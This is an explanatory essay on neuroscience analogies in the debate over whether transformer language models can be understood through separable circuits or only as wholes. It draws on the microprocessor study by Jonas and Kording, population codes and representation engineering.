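# Neuroscience analogies in the debate over whether transformers can be understood mechanistically

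## What is the dispute about, and why does the brain come into it?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through the computations of its internal parts. Much of it now concerns transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. When a model gives an answer, researchers want to identify the parts that produced it and what each contributed. They disagree about whether transformers have such parts. Some think a transformer's behaviour comes from internal circuits that can be isolated and studied separately. Others think the activity behind an answer spreads across the whole network and makes sense only as a whole. Both camps cite neuroscience, because brains pose a similar problem and neuroscientists have worked on it for longer.

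Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, outputs "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with separate machinery for each. It might have memorised the phrase from its training text. Or there might be no useful way to say which part of the model did what.

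### Transformers, features and circuits

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The rest of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately using many simple units, or neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs, which changes with the input. The weights, which set how strongly one part of the model affects another, stay fixed after training.

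Both camps can draw on one feature of this design, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention heads in the same layer work independently, and each uses only a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions where a large model may have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore avoid interfering with each other entirely. But an MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the units below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, and their signals have to overlap.

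A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer's units have activations a₁, …, aₙ, a direction gives each unit a coefficient wᵢ, and the strength of the feature is the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. If only one coefficient is nonzero, the feature belongs to a single unit. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a graph of nodes and weighted edges and describes a circuit as the smallest subgraph responsible for a given task.

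Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. The simplest method is ablation, which means switching off or removing part of the network to see what changes. A subtler method is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner (2024) explain with a pair of prompts in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on.

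Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a version of this procedure to the Dallas question. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP units, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced which on this prompt. Then they intervened in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", the model output "Sacramento". This changed output is better evidence than the internal effects, because the method guarantees some of those effects.

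The parts in this example are separable, meaning that one can change them one at a time with limited and predictable effects. The example is also a favourable case, because the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they report capturing only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and in this one the two-step route ran alongside a memorised shortcut.

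Both positions come in degrees. Someone who believes in separable circuits may hold that the whole network breaks down into understandable pieces, or only that some behaviours do, approximately. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite Herbert Simon's term "near-decomposability" for systems whose connected modules can change without disrupting one another. On the holistic side, Millière and Buckner start from distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Disabling one unit, a form of ablation, then disturbs activity across the network, and the effects of local damage become hard to interpret. They don't conclude that the project is hopeless, and they think interventions that edit whole patterns work better than ablation. Harsher critics, cited by Saphra and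 Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*, argue that nobody can feasibly reduce a large model to the sum of its parts, though they were criticising the study of single neurons. Representation engineering applies the holistic approach in practice, since its users read and change a model through activity patterns over many units without first tracing circuits.

### What counts as understanding

Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand". In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) summarises them as the system's goal (which outputs it should produce from which inputs), the representations and algorithm it uses to achieve that goal, and the physical or software medium that realises them. He et al. illustrate the levels with a cash register.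 It solves the problem of addition. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry when a sum passes nine. The same algorithm could be implemented in gears or silicon.

For the Dallas prompt, the problem is to supply the right capital, the algorithm is (in part) two successive look-ups, and the implementation is whichever heads and units carry out those look-ups. A researcher could accept this account of the algorithm and still deny that each step is located in a specific part of the network. There is some evidence for this position. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed.

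Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in Marr's levels of analysis. He et al. treat circuit studies as work on implementation, and complain that interpretability neglects the top level, which concerns what problem the model is solving. Keller and Eisenmann put circuit analysis at the level of the algorithm, as do Millière and Buckner. Davies and Khakzar split this algorithmic level into two tasks, finding out what a model represents and finding out what operations it performs on those representations. A researcher who can locate and adjust a model's representation of truth has made progress on the first task and perhaps none on the second. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about such a result and still disagree about whether anyone now understands the model.

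### How neuroscience entered the field

In the 1980s, researchers were already damaging artificial networks and finding that performance tends to decline gradually, as it does in brains. The present programme goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues in the online journal Distill. Most interpretability work at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* proposed an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", in which researchers would treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious investigation and spend thousands of hours on them if necessary. It claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues modelled these three claims on the three Theodor Schwann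 made about cells in 1839, and noted that Schwann's third had turned out to be badly wrong.

Their main evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and part of their method came directly from visual neuroscience. To show that certain units detect curves, they collected the photographs that excited each unit most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated the images to see at which angles the response faded. As further evidence, they read a curve-detecting procedure off the network's weights. When they set the weights by hand to follow it, the result behaved much like the original.

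The same essay describes a problem that the other camp now emphasizes. One unit in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, one layer had a clean car detector, but the next layer spread the car feature over units that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

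According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. In 2021 the programme moved to language, where its researchers at first took little notice of another community that was already probing networks for grammar and meaning. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They admitted that they had had much less success with MLPs, which was a serious gap because MLPs contain the units.

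By now the methods of the two fields match closely enough to set side by side.

| In neuroscience | In a transformer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion: damage or silence a region | Ablation: set activations to zero, or replace them | Which behaviours depend on the part |
| Tuning curve: plot a cell's response as a stimulus varies | Feature labelling: collect the inputs that activate a unit or feature | What the part responds to |
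| Multi-voxel pattern analysis: train a classifier on patterns in brain scans | Linear probe: train a classifier on activations | What information the activity contains |
| Connectome: map the neurons and their connections | Weights: read the connections from the model file | Which parts can influence which |

In some of these pairs, the two methods are nearly the same. Keller and Eisenmann call the linear probe "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses the neuroscientist's word "lesion" for removing a model's parameters. Engineers have long removed components just to measure how much performance drops, and *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this practice from ablation in the neuroscientist's sense, which aims at interpretation.

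Neuroscience methods have some of the same weaknesses when applied to transformers. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents it. A complete wiring map also doesn't explain what a network does. He et al. mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have mapped in full, but the map alone has not explained how the worm behaves.

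According to Hu and colleagues, the two fields also have parallel histories. Neuroscientists first asked what a single selective cell explained, and later studied what information many cells carry together. Researchers studying vision networks made the same shift a few decades later. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, circuit or population, as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

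### A brain or a compiled program?

Mechanistic interpretability has a second founding analogy, with opposite implications. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022) compares the field to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, the machine instructions that remain when the readable source code is gone. The network's weights correspond to the program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the contents of memory. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable.

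Nobody could understand a large program by trying every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Reverse engineers succeed anyway because the code is a finite description and they can divide the memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah infers that interpretability likewise depends on breaking activations into independently understandable pieces. He doesn't think distributed representation rules this out. A word's vector might have one direction for singular and plural and another for male and female. Each direction could involve every unit and still be independent of the other.

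Someone reverse engineering a program knows it has variables to find, because a programmer put them there, but nobody put variables into a transformer. Its weights come from training, which Lindsey and colleagues liken to evolution because both produce intricate results from simple rules. The program analogy is weakest in the residual stream. Olah suggests that a unit's activation function makes features more likely to line up with single units, much as a processor that operates on bytes encourages programmers to store things in bytes. The residual stream has no such function. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate all its dimensions, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to treat any single dimension as a variable. Sceptics tend to prefer the brain analogy because it leaves open whether a good decomposition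 exists, which the program analogy assumes.

Skeptics draw two arguments from neuroscience. The first is that its methods may not work even on simpler systems. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard techniques of brain research to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already knew, and the techniques did not produce a satisfactory account of how it processes information. Skeptics argue that if the techniques fail there, nobody should trust similar ones on a transformer. The second argument is that brains rely heavily on population codes, in which many neurons carry information jointly, and if transformers work the same way, they may have no separable parts to find. One can accept either argument and reject the other. Because a microprocessor is thoroughly modular, the failure of the methods on it is not evidence that a system lacks separable parts. And a network that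 spreads its information widely might still be understood with better methods.

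## What did Jonas and Kording find when they studied a microprocessor like a brain?

The idea behind the microprocessor study came from the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he asked why research on cell death was producing about 10,000 papers a year but, it seemed to him, less and less understanding. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem whose answer he already knew, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio.

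These biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many identical radios, open them and sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time. Somebody finds a wire whose removal silences the radio and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to a long metal aerial, which becomes the Most Important Component until a rival laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead. The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of parts, connections and removal effects. They can use it to replace a part that has visibly burned out, but not to repair a radio whose adjustable components are out of tune, because that fault changes neither the look of the parts nor their connections.

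Lazebnik blamed the lack of a formal, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. He also argued that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one, an inference that Jonas and Kording's later study relies on. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) applies the same satire to brain research. One of its researchers puts electrodes on a computer's motherboard, another photographs the heat coming off its parts, and a third compares a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. Much of what they publish is correct, but none of them can explain how the computer works.

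### The chip and its three behaviours

Lazebnik and Brown only imagined their experiments, but Jonas and Kording carried one out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A project called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. A simulator built from that wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

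Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Each ran for ten simulated seconds with nobody playing, so the chip did little more than start the game.

On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem the chip was meant to get around. Neuroscientists can't tell whether their algorithms will be useful because they don't have the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful because they can't test the algorithms. The chip comes with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how it works, so researchers can check a method's findings against it.

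Jonas and Kording judged their results against the account of a processor that computer science students learn. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its internal state or exchanges data with the outside. It keeps its state in one-byte registers. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic logic unit, which does the addition. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that a good method would lead at least part of the way towards this description. They gave no numerical score, so they used their own judgement to decide how far short a method had to fall to count as a failure.

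### The search for a Donkey Kong transistor

To make a lesion, they forced one transistor's input high, so that it stayed switched on. Then they started a game and checked whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame. If it didn't, they counted that game as lost. They repeated this for every transistor. In all, 1,560 lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

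The 186 transistors carry out simple, general operations, for instance as parts of an adder. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper that uses the chip to show the limits of wiring diagrams, explains that the pattern arises because one program happens to use a certain register or decoding operation at that point and another does not. If the experiment had included a fourth game, some of the 186 would probably have moved to a different list.

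Jonas and Kording counted a damaged chip as working if it drew one frame, even if it then crashed, so "no effect" means only that the damage did not stop the chip from starting up.

The lesions did show that a given game can't start with a given transistor stuck on. Jonas and Kording consider such causal facts superficial because they don't reveal what the transistor does. Knocking out the console's whole graphics chip might separate its function from the rest, but they wouldn't call that understanding either. Ablation in a transformer has the same weakness. If removing an attention head ruins a model's answers about state capitals, the head may store something about capitals, or it may do something general that answering those prompts requires.

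### Wiring and activity

Jonas and Kording also took an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections and applied it to the region around three of the registers. The resulting groups of transistors matched real roles: holding their state in time with the clock, working mostly as inverters, and controlling the registers' access to a data bus. This is one of the better results in the paper. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and neither the groups nor the complete wiring diagram explained how the processor carries out an instruction.

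For the other analyses, Jonas and Kording used the transistors' activity, treating each switch from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at certain brightness levels, with curves much like those of cells in the visual system. None of the five transistors they display has any direct connection with pixel brightness. The curves probably arise because both what is on the screen and what the chip is doing change between stages of the game.

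Next they looked at "spike words", the patterns of on and off across a group of cells at one moment. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that each one acts independently. Yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would fire together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and have often taken it as a clue to how the cells interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

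Jonas and Kording averaged the transistor switching over regions of the chip, which gave signals like the ones electrodes pick up from many brain cells at once. The signals had rhythms that differed by region, and their power was spread across frequencies roughly as it is in brains. Some neuroscientists read such a spread as a sign that a system organises itself near a critical point. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation.

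Jonas and Kording then applied a technique called Granger causality to the regional signals to look for the flow of information. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of both signals predicts Y better than Y's past alone. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher without the textbook would have had no way to tell which results were correct.

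In their last analysis, Jonas and Kording applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors together. This method takes a table X of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximates it as a product WH. Each column of W is a pattern over the transistors, the matching row of H gives the strength of that pattern over time, and no entry may be negative. They used six patterns, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. One pattern followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

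So the joint activity did carry real variables. But knowing about a clock, which only sets the pace, doesn't explain what the chip computes at each tick. Jonas and Kording could also identify the patterns only because they had the 25 signals to compare them with. Sparse autoencoders, networks that interpretability researchers train on a model's activations, also describe activity as a sum of learned patterns, using only a few at a time from a large set. Those patterns too can match something real without explaining the computation.

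### A modular machine that the methods did not take apart

Engineers know the name of each module of the 6502, the area of silicon it covers, and how its outputs depend on its inputs. Standard methods still didn't find this organisation, so a similar failure on a transformer would be weak evidence that it has no parts. Arguing from an apparent success is equally risky, because losing any one of 186 transistors on the chip stops exactly one game, yet none of them is there specifically for that game.

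The study doesn't support holism either, because the methods that covered many transistors at once (spike words, regional averages, Granger causality and factorisation) fell short along with the single-transistor methods. A researcher who took the six patterns as the right level of description would have learned about the clock but missed the adders.

Jonas and Kording reported that their methods revealed interesting structure in the chip but did not meaningfully describe its hierarchy of information processing. People sometimes describe this result as more negative than it was. For example, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, write that Jonas and Kording failed to recover meaningful high-level properties of the chip. Jonas and Kording studied only one system and didn't run the same analyses on one that lacks separable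 parts, so their work doesn't show whether the results would have differed.

### Was it a fair test?

Kording said in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that more than 80,000 people had viewed an early version of the paper, and that many loved it and many hated it.

Jonas and Kording admit that their choice of games is one weakness of the study. Starting up Donkey Kong uses many of the chip's functions at once, so researchers can't tell which of them a lesion has damaged. They write that the lesions could have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They defend the choice by saying that neuroscientists have the same problem, since hardly any animal behaviour uses only one brain function. This defence is weaker for transformers, because researchers can choose prompts that differ in little besides one fact, such as "The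 capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is".

Jonas and Kording ask how methods that can't deal with a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain. The chip is small, deterministic and open to any experiment. A deeper objection to this reasoning is that a simple system can still be a poor match for a particular method. Petrucco, a neuroscientist who studies behaviour in rodents, argues in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay he updated in 2026, that this is what went wrong. Engineers design a computer in layers and deliberately hide the workings of each layer from the others, so a programmer can write a video game without thinking about transistors. The people who designed the transistors weren't thinking about games either. So there is little reason for a transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen.

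Brains don't develop like this, because an animal can't replace its visual system with a new design that has the same connections to everything else. It can only adjust how its neurons wire and fire, a little at a time, while the whole system keeps working. Petrucco writes that "learning does not refactor," using the programmer's word for reorganising code without changing what it does. He thinks this gradual process ties the inside of a brain more closely to the world outside, and he points to neurons that respond to one famous person and to experiments that erase a specific memory in an animal. Transformers also learn through many small changes to their weights, each of which depends on how that weight affects the final output. They should therefore be more like brains than chips in this respect, which would explain why researchers find so many interpretable units in them.

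Petrucco offers this explanation as a guess, but it is plausible and accounts well for the misleading brightness curves. However, part of his evidence comes from the kind of method whose reliability is in doubt, because the chip also yielded neatly tuned units and a recognisable clock. His stronger argument is that researchers can turn features in a language model up or down and predict how the output will change. Jonas and Kording tried nothing like that on the chip. They also noted that a neuron may be upstream or downstream of a calculation and still appear tuned to its result, which applies equally to trained and designed networks.

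Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that a chip is not the best place to test brain research methods. Lindsay would use artificial neural networks, because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs and work in parallel. Lindsay also sees an advantage in nobody knowing in advance how a trained network solves its task, since researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it. A method passes the test if it produces a hypothesis that survives new experiments on the network. Some of the results Lindsay reviews suggest that a unit can closely track something in the world and still contribute little to what the network does. In several studies of artificial networks, how sharply single units were tuned mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists would have assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes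 went with worse performance.

### Kording's argument about compression

The 2017 paper has only a short passage on artificial neural networks. Jonas and Kording describe them as another system people are trying to reverse engineer, with some progress on image classifiers and almost none on more complex networks. They infer that if networks trained by gradient descent (many small adjustments that reduce error) are this hard to understand, brains that learn in a similar way may be too.

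Two years later, Kording and Timothy Lillicrap made a different argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Practitioners understand that code, but nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the problem may be more than a shortage of good methods, because people can only understand something that has a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go that well, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter. Object recognition seems similar. When they wrote, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard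 collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks made no sense to people. Most of the information in a network comes from the world, and much of it consists of particular facts that can't be derived from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should study the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, which can be described briefly.

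Sceptics about mechanistic interpretability can use this argument against the hope of a short account of a whole model. It has less force against an account of one behaviour, such as the two-step reasoning from Dallas to Austin. It also doesn't show that a network lacks separable parts. An encyclopaedia is very hard to compress, but one can still read or correct its entries one by one. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that strong modularity might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. Lindsay replies that there should at least be some description of a network shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. This is a modest claim, since such a description could still be far too long for anyone to grasp.

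### Better methods on the same chip

As remedies, Jonas and Kording suggested experiments that isolate one computation, for instance by controlling exactly which code the processor runs during a lesion. They also thought better theory would help, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. They suggested that new methods of analysis could search explicitly for hierarchy or combine data from many processors, and proposed testing such methods on the chip itself. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) later listed the simulator among the datasets for testing methods that infer causes from observations.

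Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the problem that Granger causality had handled badly. They disturbed each distinct transistor in turn and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. True causal links were rare, about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of activity. They then trained a small transformer on one half of the chip to identify the linked pairs from undisturbed recordings, and tested it on the other half. On Donkey Kong its average precision was 0.48, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on the other two games, which it had not seen in training.

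That is a large improvement, but the method needs thousands of known causal links to learn from, and neuroscientists rarely have those. Wang and Kording also found that a transistor's effects change over time. Disturbing one transistor altered a large part of the chip at one moment and almost nothing at another. A single lesion result is therefore even less informative than the 2017 study suggested.

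Méloux and colleagues instead started with the correct explanation of the chip. They used simulators of the 6502 at three levels (transistors, logic gates and instructions) and asked which measures can show whether a higher-level account is true of the level below. The measures that worked involve changing something in the high-level account, making the corresponding change in the low-level system, and checking that the results agree. To see whether a measure would also reject a false account, they broke the lower level by fixing one bit of the accumulator at zero. They ran similar tests on nine other systems and compared more than thirty measures. Those based on observation alone were unreliable. The only measures that passed every test were causal ones that also disturbed the parts the explanation had left out as irrelevant. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose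 a false account.

These tests ran single instructions instead of whole games, as Jonas and Kording had recommended. But Méloux and colleagues supplied both the explanations and the mapping between levels. In the tests on the 6502, that mapping compared register contents at every level, so no method had to work out which transistors make up a register. The measures can check an existing account of the chip but don't produce one from recordings, which is what Jonas and Kording had asked of neuroscience.

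## If brains use population codes, must transformers be understood as wholes?

The sceptics' other argument from neuroscience is that brains rely on population codes and transformers may too. This argument depends on whether information that many units carry jointly can still be separated, not on the microprocessor.

### How a population code works

Suppose four neurons respond to the direction of an arm movement. Each fires fastest at its preferred direction, which is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each fires at 10 + 10cos(d) spikes per second, where d is the difference between its preferred direction and the direction of the movement. For a movement at 30 degrees, the rates are 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5.

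None of these rates is enough on its own to identify the direction. For example, the neuron that prefers 0 degrees would also fire at 18.7 for a movement at 330 degrees. Adding one arrow per neuron recovers the direction, if each arrow points in its neuron's preferred direction and is as long as that neuron's firing rate. The horizontal arrows add up to about 17.3 to the right and the vertical ones to 10 upwards, so the combined arrow points to 30 degrees.

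If we use 100 neurons with evenly spaced preferences and subtract the baseline rate of 10 from each neuron's firing rate before adding, losing one neuron shifts the estimate by at most about 0.6 degrees. With only four neurons, losing the one that prefers 90 degrees would move the estimate from 30 to 16 degrees. A researcher who silenced the 100 neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them matters, although together they supply the whole estimate.

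But the hundred neurons carry only two numbers, the rightward and upward parts of the movement. If each neuron's rate changes by an amount proportional to the sine of its preferred direction, the upward part changes and the rightward part stays the same. The two numbers are therefore separable, even though nearly every neuron contributes to both.

### What recordings from brains show

*Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) reports a population code in two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys reached from a central point towards targets in eight directions while researchers recorded from the motor cortex. The analysis used 475 cells, all broadly tuned. Adding up the cells' directional signals gave an estimate that was, on average, within 14.6 degrees of the movement. In one example, the estimate pointed the right way 160 milliseconds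 before the arm moved. When Georgopoulos and colleagues drew random samples of the recorded cells, the estimate became steadier as they added cells, but improved little beyond about 150. They inferred from this resampling that the code is "relatively immune to cell loss", but did not test this by damaging the cortex.

Some later researchers doubt that these cells represent directions at all. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues that a system evolving from one moment to the next explains the cells' activity better than tuning does, though this is still an explanation in terms of the population.

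Holists can find stronger support in work on the prefrontal cortex. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two pictures in sequence. Depending on the task, the monkeys then either judged whether a second sequence matched or picked out the two pictures in order from three. Many cells had mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depended on several things at once, such as the task and the picture.

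Some of these cells responded to combinations in ways that adding up separate responses can't reproduce. Such cells let a weighted sum separate cases it otherwise couldn't. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, no weighted sum of the two with a single cutoff can pick out the cases where exactly one of them is 1. With an added cell that fires only when both are 1, so that its output is xy, the sum x + y − 2xy equals 1 in exactly those cases and 0 otherwise. In the monkeys, the population's activity varied in more independent ways on correct trials than on errors, and this difference disappeared when the analysis left out these responses to combinations. It is not clear how common such responses are, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited amounts in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

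The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups, has since recorded from most of the mouse brain during a single task, in which the mouse turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report data from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons. A decoder could recover the wheel's speed from the activity in 163 of the 201 regions with enough data. It could tell from almost every region whether the mouse had just received a reward.

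Other information was less widespread. When the analysis held other variables constant, 4% of neurons tracked the mouse's upcoming choice and only 0.5% tracked the side of the stimulus. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% of neurons tracked the stimulus side, perhaps because many cells there respond to parts of the screen where the stimulus never appeared.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a behaviour, but they can't tell whether each system makes its own contribution. The wheel-speed signal could reach so many regions because the brain circulates copies of its motor commands, or because the mouse feels its paws move. The reward signal may mostly reflect licking. In earlier experiments, animals sometimes behaved much as before when researchers silenced regions that seemed to be weighing evidence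 for a decision.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed them pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Of 993 units (some were small clusters of cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded to varied pictures of the same person or thing. One fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston by herself. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

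Researchers continue to find these "concept cells". In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues don't believe that each concept has its own cell. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows, so a cell found to respond to Jennifer Aniston in that time probably responds to other things too. But someone could identify the person from the activity of very few cells, which is far from a code spread across all of them.

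Brains use both broad and narrow codes, and the reasons for the broad ones may not apply to transformers. Brain cells are noisy and sometimes die, and sharing information among hundreds of them protects it. A transformer's units don't die, and they share information at least partly because of superposition, which researchers can see directly in artificial networks. Sceptics can therefore establish this sharing without neuroscience, but they still need support for the claim that sharing units makes functions inseparable.

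### Circuits or populations?

David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two styles of explanation in neuroscience. They name the Sherringtonian view after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections from neuron to neuron. This view explains thought the same way, through particular cells in particular circuits. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who studied how networks compute collectively, explains thought through the activity of whole populations of neurons. On this view, the activity of n neurons at one moment is a point in an n-dimensional space, and thinking is movement through such spaces or transformation between them. These spaces explain behaviour, though the wiring may explain how they arise.

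The two views give different accounts of how a monkey judges which way dots are moving. In the Sherringtonian account, cells in one visual area detect motion and send signals to cells in the parietal cortex. Those cells add up the evidence until it crosses a threshold and the monkey moves its eyes. A Hopfieldian replies that many of the parietal cells don't accumulate evidence individually, but that the accumulation is clear in their combined activity.

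Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, but they accept that a Sherringtonian can allow for population codes, provided each neuron's role follows from its own properties and connections. Population effects count against circuit explanations only if attempts to explain them through circuits fail. Neuroscientists are still debating the matter, and both men spoke at a 2023 CCN session on it, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

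Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the contrast to language models in *Representation Engineering*. They classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and wrote that the Sherringtonian approach had explained simple mechanisms in the brain but had been less successful with complex ones. They presented representation engineering as the missing Hopfieldian alternative.

Zou and colleagues' basic method for reading a model imitates a brain scan. They give the model many passages and ask it, for instance, to consider how much honesty each contains. They then fit a linear model to the recorded activations to find a direction that tracks the concept. If there are few examples, the direction may instead track a superficial property they share. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% under the standard evaluation and 59.2%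 under an alternative one, while directions read from its activations picked the right answer about 70% of the time. Zou and colleagues also changed models' representations to make the models more honest, and report an 18.1-point gain over ordinary accuracy on the same test.

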